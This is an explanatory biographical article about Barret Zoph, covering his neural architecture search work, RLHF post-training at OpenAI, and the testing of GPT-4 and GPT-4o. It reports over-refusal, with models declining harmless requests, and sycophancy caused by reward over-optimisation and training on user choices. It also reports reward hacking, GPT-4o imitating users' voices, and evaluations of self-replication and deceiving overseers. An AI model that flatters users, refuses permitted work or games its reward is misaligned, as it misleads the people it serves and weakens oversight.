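# Barret Zoph: post-training research at OpenAI, his departures and his return

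## Who is Barret Zoph, and what does a head of post-training do?

Barret Zoph is a machine-learning researcher who led post-training research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2022 to 2024. Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, converse, refuse some requests and use tools. Zoph worked at Google Brain from 2016 to 2022 and at OpenAI from August 2022 to September 2024. He then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab and served as its chief technology officer, returned to OpenAI from January 2026 until that summer, and has been a vice president of research at Google DeepMind since August 2026.

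IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), a Chinese news report on his return to Google, says that in his first job at OpenAI he managed the post-training team day to day and turned base models, meaning models fresh from pre-training, into products. Google spokesman Thomas Schoenfelder said the company looked forward to his bringing expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training to the team behind Gemini, Google's family of models. His work on reinforcement learning dates from his first years at Google.

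### Google Brain, 2016 to 2022

Zoph came from the natural-language group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and joined Google Brain, then Google's deep-learning research group, through its residency programme. He spent six years there, according to *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, a Reuters report by Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat. His best-known paper dates from his first year there.

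In 2016 researchers still designed most neural networks by hand, choosing the number of layers, the size of each and the connections between them. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, gave that job to a second network, which they called the controller. The controller describes an image classifier one choice at a time, such as the height and width of a layer's filters, the number of filters, or which earlier layers feed into it. A program builds the classifier and trains it from scratch, in 50 passes over 45,000 labelled images. The controller's reward is the cube of the classifier's best accuracy, over the last five passes, on 5,000 images that the researchers held back from training.

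Ordinary training does not work for the controller, because accuracy is not a smooth function of its choices. Zoph and Le therefore used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and reward. After each trial they moved the controller's parameters in the direction

(R − b) × gradient of log P(choices)

where R is the reward, b is a running average of earlier accuracies and P is the probability that the controller had given to the choices it made. A network that beats the average makes its own design more probable in the next round. One that falls short makes its design less probable.

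Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs), and the controller tried 12,800 designs. The best result was an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, against 3.74% for a comparable hand-made network called DenseNet. The win was narrower than the abstract makes it look. Another version of DenseNet had already reached 3.46%, but Zoph and Le set that aside as not an exact comparison because it used a parameter-saving device that their network lacked. The controller's own 39-layer design had an error rate of 4.47%, and it reached 3.65% only after the researchers added 40 filters to every layer. The margin was clearer on a language task, where the search found a new kind of recurrent cell that lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) to 62.4, 3.6 points better than the previous best.

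The search also took an enormous amount of computing. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, report that it used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days (the paper prints "GPU-hours", evidently a slip). A survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2023), *Neural Architecture Search*, gives two weeks instead, but Zoph's own figure is probably more reliable. The 2017 paper cut the search to 500 GPUs for four days by looking only for a small building block on CIFAR-10, then stacking copies of it to classify the larger photographs of ImageNet. The stacked network classified 82.7% of them correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design. Surprisingly, choosing the blocks at random did only slightly worse than reinforcement learning, so much of the success came from the researchers' choice of which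 options to include in the search. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, with Zoph third of five authors, let all candidate networks share one set of weights instead of training each from scratch. Their search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, a more than thousandfold reduction in GPU-hours.

White and colleagues write that automated design had existed since the late 1980s, but that Zoph and Le's paper drew wide attention to it, and more than a thousand papers followed within a few years. Reinforcement learning then fell out of favour. Evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation both beat it in direct comparisons, and weight-sharing methods became popular because they needed much less computation. More recent systems also drop the fixed set of design options. *Structuring Open-Ended NAS* (Sakuma, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026),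 for example, has a language model write candidate networks directly as source code.

Zoph's later Google work moved to language models. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), which lists Fedus and Zoph as equal contributors, was about pre-training. A Switch layer holds many parallel sub-networks, or "experts", and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to exactly one of them, so the number of parameters can grow while the computation per token stays the same. The router learned with only one expert per token, although earlier researchers had conjectured that it needed at least two. With the same computing resources, pre-training was up to seven times faster, and the largest models had about a trillion parameters.

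Instruction tuning is closer to his OpenAI job. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that show the wanted answers. In instruction tuning, the examples are existing language tasks rephrased as instructions. Google's main collection of this kind, Flan 2022, first appeared in a 2022 paper by Chung and colleagues. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), which lists Zoph ninth of eleven authors, tested which parts of the method mattered. Trained on the full mixture of 1,836 tasks, a model of 3 billion parameters scored 50.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The score was 45.4% without careful balancing of the data sources and 41.7% without "input inversion", which turns an example round so that the model has to produce, say, the question from the answer. Longpre and colleagues did not use people's ratings of the model's answers, partly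 because so little of that data was public.

### Post-training in three steps

OpenAI did have ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard historical account of how the company used them, and describes a set of models called InstructGPT. OpenAI's alignment team released the paper in March 2022. Zoph, who was not an author, arrived five months later, and his team inherited the approach.

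The researchers started with GPT-3, a pre-trained model that continued text well but often failed to do what the user wanted. The first step was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts.

Writing good answers is slow, and comparing them is quicker. So in the second step the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r, the score. For each pair the training minimises

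loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1.0, the probability is σ(1.0) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would change the scores much more. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 0.73, because only the gap matters.

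The third step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO shifts the model towards answers that score well. (Zoph and colleagues had trained their architecture controller with PPO in 2017, so the machinery was familiar to him.) The researchers did not maximise the score alone, however. For an answer y they maximised

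r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model from the first step. The average of the logarithm over the answers given by the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far that model has moved from the starting model. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalized.

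An invented case shows what the price does. A user describes a business plan and asks for an opinion. Answer A praises the plan and scores 2.0. Answer B points out a hole in it and scores 1.8. The starting model would have given A 1% of the time and B 20% of the time. If training makes the model give A every time, the divergence is log(1/0.01) = 4.6; if it makes the model give B every time, the divergence is log(1/0.20) = 1.6. With β = 0.1 the totals are

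- A: 2.0 − 0.1 × 4.6 = 1.54
- B: 1.8 − 0.1 × 1.6 = 1.64

so B is the better choice although the reward model scores it lower. At β = 0.05 the totals are 1.77 and 1.72, and A wins. The crossover lies near 0.07. (An actual optimum would spread probability over both answers, but the pull is in the same direction.)

The method was meant to produce answers people preferred, and it did. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. When a task called for sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the first Flan collection, from 2021, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the result 78% of the time. They attribute this to public datasets consisting largely of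 classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while some 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. The comparison doesn't show how the later Flan 2022 mixture would have done, because it did not exist yet.

### What an imperfect reward does

Zoph and Le based their controller's reward on a measurement, the share of pictures a network classified correctly. A reward model instead predicts what a person would say. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of new labellers about 70% of the time. That is respectable, since the labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. But the models still overrate many answers, and because reinforcement learning searches for high scores, it finds these answers as well as good ones. The overrated answers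 tend to account for more of the gain as the search continues. In reward over-optimisation, the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving or has begun to fall. Ouyang and colleagues added the β penalty to limit this.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy, is one form this can take. In the business plan example, a gap of 0.2 between the two answers' scores corresponds to σ(0.2) = 0.55, so labellers would choose the flattering answer only 55 times in 100. But a model that simply maximises the score gives the flattering answer every time. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model, because praise is pleasant to read and checking a claim takes time, so the agreeable answer wins a few more comparisons than it should.

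Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because they cared most about those. They said they had left the harder design decisions for later. Optimisation exploits this kind of gap between the reward and the real aim, and the penalty only partly prevents this. It holds the model near its starting point, so it cannot remove flattery that was already in the example answers, and a high β also blocks improvements. OpenAI faced this problem publicly in April 2025, after Zoph had left, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic.

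By 2026 post-training covers much more than these three steps. The largest addition is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. This resembles the 2016 controller, whose reward also came from a check rather than an opinion. Developers use this kind of reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length and to call tools over many steps. They also use other models to grade answers against written rules, which is cheaper than paying people. A checkable reward removes the flattery problem where it applies, because pleasing wording can't make a wrong answer correct. It still has loopholes, since code can pass the tests without doing the job. Developers also still depend on somebody's judgement for tone, tact and whether to refuse a request, because there is no such check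 for these.

### What the head of the team decides

Most of the job is deciding what goes into this process and when to stop it. That includes choosing whose prompts the model practises on and who writes and ranks the answers. Ouyang and colleagues drew mainly on requests from customers who were trying out earlier versions, allowed at most 200 prompts per user and removed personal details. Over 96% of the material was English. They hired labellers through Upwork and Scale AI, and kept those who did well on a screening test for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and for spotting harmful text. The resulting model, they wrote, follows the preferences of those labellers and of the researchers who instructed them, a much smaller group than its users. Longpre and colleagues' results also suggest that these choices are important, because the mix of data can matter as much as the amount.

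A head of post-training influences a model's tone, refusals, honesty and handling of uncertainty most directly through the reward. Someone has to decide what counts as a better answer when helpfulness and caution conflict, how large β should be, and which qualities deserve a separate score. Not every quality can be included. The InstructGPT team at first asked labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

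The team has to evaluate the model with measures other than the reward, or it will only learn that the model has become good at getting high scores from the reward model. The InstructGPT researchers tested on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training, used labellers who had produced none of the training data, and ran separate tests for truthfulness, toxicity and bias. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers reversed most of this decline by mixing some of the original pre-training text into the third step.

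Deciding whether a model is ready for release means weighing trade-offs of this kind, because no single score can show that it is fit for use. One version may follow instructions better but translate worse, while another may refuse more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Even the final InstructGPT models invented facts, gave long, hedging answers to simple questions and accepted false premises in questions. The head of post-training has to judge whether to delay a release to fix such faults or leave them for the next version.

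## What did his team do at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024?

Zoph joined OpenAI in August or September 2022 (accounts differ), less than four months before the company launched ChatGPT on 30 November. He worked with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its work on reinforcement learning. Liam Fedus, Zoph's co-author on *Switch Transformers* at Google, was also working on ChatGPT by the launch.

The contributor lists OpenAI publishes with its models are the best evidence of how it organised post-training. In March 2023, Schulman was listed as "overall lead" for reinforcement learning and alignment, and Zoph as "overall training lead" in the same group. In the 2024 list for GPT-4o, the two men shared the title of "post-training organization leads", and Fedus and Luke Metz were "post-training leads". Schulman left for OpenAI's rival Anthropic in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024), so Zoph ran the organisation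 without him for less than two months before resigning that September.

Zoph was a vice president by the end of this period. A seminar notice from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives his title as "VP of Research (Post-Training)" at OpenAI. The notice also places Schulman at Anthropic, so it dates from August 2024 or later. OpenAI's lists leave out corporate ranks, and the date of his promotion is not public.

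### ChatGPT, November 2022

ChatGPT began as a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, before Zoph arrived. His team trained it to hold a conversation. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that it used the InstructGPT method with different data. Human trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with help from model-written suggestions. The researchers converted the InstructGPT examples into the same dialogue format and mixed them with the new dialogues. The rankings for the reward model came from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, and the researchers repeated the process several times.

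OpenAI published no before-and-after figures for ChatGPT, but it listed the chatbot's faults and traced some of them to post-training. ChatGPT was wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and because of reward over-optimisation. It also stated falsehoods convincingly. OpenAI found this hard to fix because there was no source of truth to check answers against during reinforcement learning, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Supervised fine-tuning added to the problem because trainers wrote confidently about facts they knew, and a model that lacks those facts learns to sound equally confident.

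At the end of the post, OpenAI thanked more than 80 people without giving their roles. Schulman comes first and Zoph second. The next ten names are alphabetical by first name, so OpenAI probably put Schulman and Zoph at the top deliberately. That is good evidence that Zoph had a leading part in ChatGPT, though it doesn't show which decisions were his. Long Ouyang, first author of the InstructGPT paper, is further down the list.

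### GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists Zoph as "overall training lead" in its section on reinforcement learning and alignment. Pre-training had a separate overall lead, Jakub Pachocki, and that section does not name Zoph. The report also lists Zoph as a contributor to datasets, data infrastructure, model safety, refusals, the main post-training runs and the evaluation of ChatGPT. Other people led specific areas, including Shengjia Zhao (the reward model) and Johannes Heidecke and Chong Zhang (refusals and model safety). Later in 2023, OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors*, which lists contributors to the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, credited Zoph and 17 others with deployment, alignment and post-training research.

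The main innovation that OpenAI described in GPT-4's post-training was a second kind of reward. After ordinary RLHF, its models still gave criminal advice in some cases and refused innocent requests in others, partly because the instructions to labellers had been too vague. So the researchers wrote explicit rules and had GPT-4 itself apply them. The grading model received an answer and a rubric, and sorted the answer into one of four classes:

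- a refusal in the style OpenAI wanted
- a refusal in the wrong style, such as an evasive or rambling one
- an answer with disallowed content
- a safe answer that was not a refusal

The researchers rewarded the model for refusing harmful prompts and for answering a set of prompts they knew to be safe. A model rewarded only for refusing will learn to refuse too much. An early version of GPT-4, asked where to find cheap cigarettes, replied that its programming did not allow it to help people obtain harmful products. The later version warned about smoking and then listed places to look.

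GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. It followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive subjects, such as medical advice and self-harm, 29% more often. Given prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, it produced such text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. It also scored 19 percentage points higher on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy. Zoph's team cannot take credit for all of these large improvements, because GPT-4 had a better pre-trained model as well as new post-training.

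OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on only a few tests. On TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the pre-trained GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but RLHF improved it a great deal. OpenAI had not checked whether any of the test's questions were in the post-training data, so the true gain may be smaller. On multiple-choice exams, the two versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam results, which it was best known for at the time, came mainly from pre-training.

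Post-training also made GPT-4's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answers were right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%. OpenAI measured the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, but post-training damaged this "significantly". One plausible reason is that pre-training rewards a model for giving accurate probabilities to text, while RLHF pushes it towards whichever answer scores best.

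### GPT-4o, May 2024

GPT-4o ("o" for "omni") handles text, images and sound in a single network, so it can reply to speech in about a third of a second. OpenAI presented it in a live broadcast on 13 May 2024. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, hosted, and Zoph and Mark Chen demonstrated the model on stage. Zoph pointed a phone camera at a handwritten equation, and the model gave him hints for solving it. He also talked through some computer code with the model.

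Zoph jointly headed the post-training organisation, and OpenAI also credited him with helping on the demonstration's content and helping write the launch announcement. Separate groups under Alexander Kirillov, James Betker and Yu Zhang led post-training for audio. Johannes Heidecke led safety, and Tejal Patwardhan led the tests for catastrophic risks. By September 2024 Zoph's role was even further from individual experiments. OpenAI's credits for o1, its first reasoning model, list him under executive leadership, with the word "organization" beside his name.

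OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card*, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, on 8 August 2024, almost three months after the launch. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had tried successive versions of the model from early March to late June. Much of the card is about speech, which OpenAI held back in May when it released the model with text output only.

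The card gives before-and-after figures for post-training. An early version correctly refused to identify a person by voice in 83% of cases, and the released version did so in 98%. Correct responses to requests it should answer, such as naming the speaker of a famous quotation, rose from 70% to 83%. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse to guess things a voice cannot reveal, such as intelligence, and to hedge when asked about an accent. Accuracy on those requests rose from 60% to 84%. Refusals the model had learned in text carried over to speech: it avoided unsafe output in 95% of text cases and 93% of audio cases. But it wrongly refused nearly a fifth of the harmless requests in the same tests.

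In rare cases during testing, the model unexpectedly began imitating the user's voice. The researchers used approved voices as the examples in post-training and added a separate program that stops the output if the voice changes. The program caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests.

OpenAI also tested for catastrophic risks under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it adopted in 2023. OpenAI may not release a model that scores "high" in any category until safeguards bring the score down to "medium".

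| Category | Main test | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking contests, ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school, 0% of college and 1% of professional tasks | Low |
| Biological threats | Questions on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 69% correct, taking the consensus of ten answers | Low |
| Persuasion | Political articles and chats, compared with articles by professional writers | More persuasive than the human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall | Borderline medium |
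| Autonomy | 100 attempts at tasks needed for a model to copy itself and acquire resources | 0% success | Low |

Two outside organisations tested GPT-4o after its launch. METR ran it on 86 long tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested for the abilities a model would need to trick its overseers, and concluded that GPT-4o probably could not do so with catastrophic results.

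The system card has no test for sycophancy. Its closest passage, on emotional reliance, describes testers who wrote to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One wrote, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared benign and that it intended to study the matter further.

### Was the safety testing rushed?

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to hurry the Preparedness tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

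OpenAI denied cutting corners. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff, but said the company had tested extensively, both internally and externally, and would allow more time in future. A member of the Preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said the team had done practice runs in the weeks before the launch and then fitted the tests into a single week, which was "squeezed" but sufficient. In April, the team had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would release an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming. Even so, the team member said the approach was "just not the best way to do it".

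The two sides therefore agree that the testing took a single week but disagree about whether that was enough. The published results suggest that haste did not lead to a dangerous release. GPT-4o was so far from succeeding at the autonomy tasks and the harder hacking tasks that a few more weeks of testing would probably not have changed those ratings. Persuasion was closer, but the doubt there was between low and medium, and OpenAI's rules allowed release at either level. The employees' complaint was mainly about the process, and it is reasonable because the same hurry could be dangerous with a more capable model. At launch, OpenAI had also told the public only that no category scored above medium, and it did not publish the details until August.

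Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article from that September, includes similar complaints from employees about rushed launches and inadequate testing. The Washington Post did not name Zoph. OpenAI listed him among more than 20 people under "additional leadership" for GPT-4o, but nothing published shows that he chose the launch date or shortened the tests.

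### Training on users' choices

More than a year after Zoph left, Schechner, Jin and Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported a different concern about GPT-4o's training in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025), which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred. People involved in the training said OpenAI had distilled these choices into a training signal it called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

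The principle is the same as in InstructGPT, but users, unlike paid labellers, have no written instructions and often choose the answer they like without checking it. They also supply far more data, so the training can pick up much weaker preferences. Suppose users choose a flattering answer over a plain one 51 times in 100. In 1,000 comparisons, chance typically moves the result by about 1.6 percentage points, enough to hide this preference. In a million, chance moves it by only about 0.05 points, so the preference is clear.

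According to Schechner and colleagues, pre-release versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on this signal were not much better at science or reasoning in internal tests. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The signal also increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day, which one person who had worked on the model called a "wow" bump. After this success, engineers kept using the signal to post-train later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

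This account relies on anonymous sources, but several of them worked on the model, and OpenAI did not deny that it trains on user feedback. A spokeswoman said the company balances this feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. The company also said it had since changed its training to keep the feedback from having too much influence. In a December 2025 memo, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still asked staff for "better use of user signals".

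### The update of April 2025

OpenAI has changed GPT-4o many times since May 2024, so the name covers a series of models. In late April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users so heavily that people complained at once. Within days, Altman announced that OpenAI had withdrawn the update for free users and would soon withdraw it for paying users. Fortune pointed out that the behaviour contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for how models should act, under which the assistant should not flatter users or agree with them all the time.

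That May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation, may also have contributed. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared the prompts from before and after the withdrawal, and the earlier one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and match their "vibe".

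Zoph had left seven months before this update, so responsibility for releasing it lies with the people who were at OpenAI in 2025. By then, the company had also substantially reduced the time and resources it spent on safety tests, according to a Financial Times report from earlier that April cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

If the Wall Street Journal's sources are right, OpenAI was already training GPT-4o heavily on paired choices before May 2024, when Zoph and Schulman jointly ran the post-training organisation, so it is fair to trace the practice to the organisation in his time. But the journalists do not name him or report who approved the method, when staff gave their warnings or who heard them. They also give no dates for the updates that continued to rely on paired choices, so some may date from his last months at OpenAI. Nobody has published a measurement of how sycophantic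 the original May 2024 model was.

In 2025 the consequences became much more serious than annoying praise. Some people became delusional or manic during long conversations with GPT-4o, and families sued OpenAI over suicides and delusions, accusing it of putting engagement before safety. OpenAI said it was still unclear how far AI had caused such illness, and whether those affected would have become ill anyway. Schechner and colleagues place the first signs of this harm in the spring of that year, well after Zoph had left.

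But many users loved GPT-4o. They protested when OpenAI replaced it with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, and Altman restored it for paying subscribers. They protested again in February 2026, when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for good. Fortune (2026) reported that by then OpenAI had taken users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth into account in newer models, which let them choose a friendlier tone.

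## What has he said about model behaviour and safety?

Zoph's main public discussion of model behaviour and safety was a seminar he gave with John Schulman at Stanford on 28 January 2025. Both had left OpenAI by then, so they were looking back on their own work and did not speak for the company.

The abstract of Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025) covers ChatGPT's history from the first prototypes to a large-scale product. It lists three difficulties in post-training: fine-tuning the model for conversation, handling "alignment issues" and preparing it for large-scale use. It refers to "innovative solutions" to these without naming any, and does not mention refusals, human labelling or written rules of behaviour. It ends with open problems, including ethical questions, factual accuracy and the model's understanding of context. The abstract is joint, so nothing in it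 can be credited to Zoph alone.

In a May 2024 interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman said that post-training narrows a model to one persona, a helpful assistant. Zoph did not take part in the interview.

### Is factual accuracy still an open problem?

More than two years before the seminar, OpenAI had named made-up answers as a fault of ChatGPT in its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT*. The post also describes a related fault, in which the model could reply that it didn't know an answer, then give it correctly when the user rephrased the question slightly. An "I don't know" from the model therefore didn't reliably mean that it couldn't answer the question.

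OpenAI later tried to fix this through the reward. TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025) summarised an interview with Schwarzer, an OpenAI researcher, on the day GPT-5 came out in August 2025. According to the summary, OpenAI rebuilt its post-training from scratch after an early version of GPT-5 fell short of internal targets, and changed the reward to penalise false assertions.

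Some invented numbers show why this should help. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × c

points from answering, so answering pays only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With no penalty, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is more than 75% likely.

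A large penalty can also lead a model to withhold correct answers. At c = 9 the threshold is 90%, so the model would do best to withhold even answers that are 80% likely to be right. OpenAI had already faced this trade-off with ChatGPT. The method also works only if the developer can tell which answers are false and the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Post-training had made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

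TBPN Digest reports that GPT-5 was much more honest about uncertainty than o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and much less prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task properly. This is a second-hand account of a developer's view of its own product, so it is weak evidence for the size of the improvement. But correcting a reward that had encouraged guessing plausibly helped.

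Even when a developer can measure such faults, it may release the model anyway. In May 2025, after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained how it decided whether to release a model. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for made-up facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. Experienced staff who knew the Model Spec tried each model and relied partly on "judgment and taste".

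That account describes OpenAI after Zoph left, so it does not show what standard he had applied. It does support the seminar's description of factual accuracy as unsolved. Post-training can make a model invent fewer facts, but neither OpenAI account suggests that it does so reliably enough to consider the problem solved.

### Thinking Machines Lab's commitments

Thinking Machines Lab published its launch statement in February 2025, three weeks after the seminar. It gives the company's position and not Zoph's own.

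The company said the best safety measures come from combining research done in advance with careful real-world testing. It promised to prevent misuse of its models while giving users as much freedom as possible, and to share its methods for building safe systems with the rest of the industry. It also planned to publish code, datasets and model specifications to help outside researchers work on alignment. It expected that lessons from existing methods, such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and monitoring after release, would still apply to more capable systems.

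These commitments are broad. Preventing misuse and maximising freedom conflict whenever a request could be either harmful or innocent, and the company does not explain in the statement how it would choose. It also does not set a level of risk at which it would hold a model back, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework.

Zoph has no known public position on catastrophic risk from AI, on regulation or on the pace of development.

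## Why did he leave OpenAI, return and leave again?

Zoph described his first departure from OpenAI, in September 2024, as a career decision. Thinking Machines Lab later dismissed him as chief technology officer, and the people involved disagree about why. He left OpenAI for the second time in June 2026, and neither he nor the company has explained why.

### Three resignations in one day

On 25 September 2024, Mira Murati announced that she was leaving OpenAI. Within hours, Zoph and his manager, chief research officer Bob McGrew, announced that they were leaving too.

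In a note to colleagues that he also posted on X, Zoph said that leaving was a personal decision about the next phase of his career and that it was a natural point to look for opportunities elsewhere. He thanked Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for their support and said he was optimistic about the company. He mentioned no disagreement over safety or anything else.

Altman told staff that the three had made their decisions independently and amicably. He said the timing of Murati's decision made it sensible to announce all the departures together, so that the company could hand over to new leaders at once. Mark Chen became head of research, and Liam Fedus took over post-training until March 2025, when he left to start his own company.

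Altman's account is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Within five months Zoph and Murati had launched a company together, and according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, 20 colleagues followed her out of OpenAI. Zoph and Murati may have planned the company before resigning, or agreed on it afterwards. Farewell notes are also weak evidence of motive, because people leaving a company seldom criticise it in public.

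Murati had a difficult history with Altman. According to Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move*, court documents show that she was a core source of the evidence behind the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. She later testified that she couldn't trust everything he said, according to The Verge's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* (Field, 2026). Zoph has not said that he shared her distrust, and his return to OpenAI sixteen months after he left suggests he had no lasting objection to working for Altman.

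### Chief technology officer at Thinking Machines Lab

The company launched in February 2025 with Murati as chief executive, Zoph as chief technology officer and John Schulman as chief scientist. In July it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion. This was the largest first funding round in Silicon Valley's history, according to Kahn and Goldman's 2026 Fortune article, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*.

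Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025 as a restricted test version. It lets researchers and developers do their own post-training without running a GPU cluster. A customer chooses an openly available model and writes the training program on an ordinary computer. The program sends examples to the company's servers, which calculate the changes to the model and apply them. The program can also get answers from the model, score them and send the scores back, so Tinker supports both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

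To keep this affordable, Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. If a layer's weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 table, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might add the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 32 and the other 32 by 4,096. Together these hold 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many as the full table. Because the original weights stay fixed, many customers can share one copy of the large model.

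Tinker provides tools for the kind of work that Zoph's team had done at OpenAI, but his title doesn't reliably show how much he contributed to Tinker. According to The Independent's summary of a January 2026 Wall Street Journal story, he had moved to a technical role with fewer responsibilities in July 2025. Zoph told the Journal that managers commonly return to hands-on work, and that he had done so for two months and taken part in several projects.

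Thinking Machines had begun to lose senior people before Zoph left. Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, joined Meta in October 2025. Late that year, Thinking Machines was in talks to raise more money at a $50 billion valuation, more than four times its July valuation, and Tinker was still its only product.

### The dismissal of January 2026

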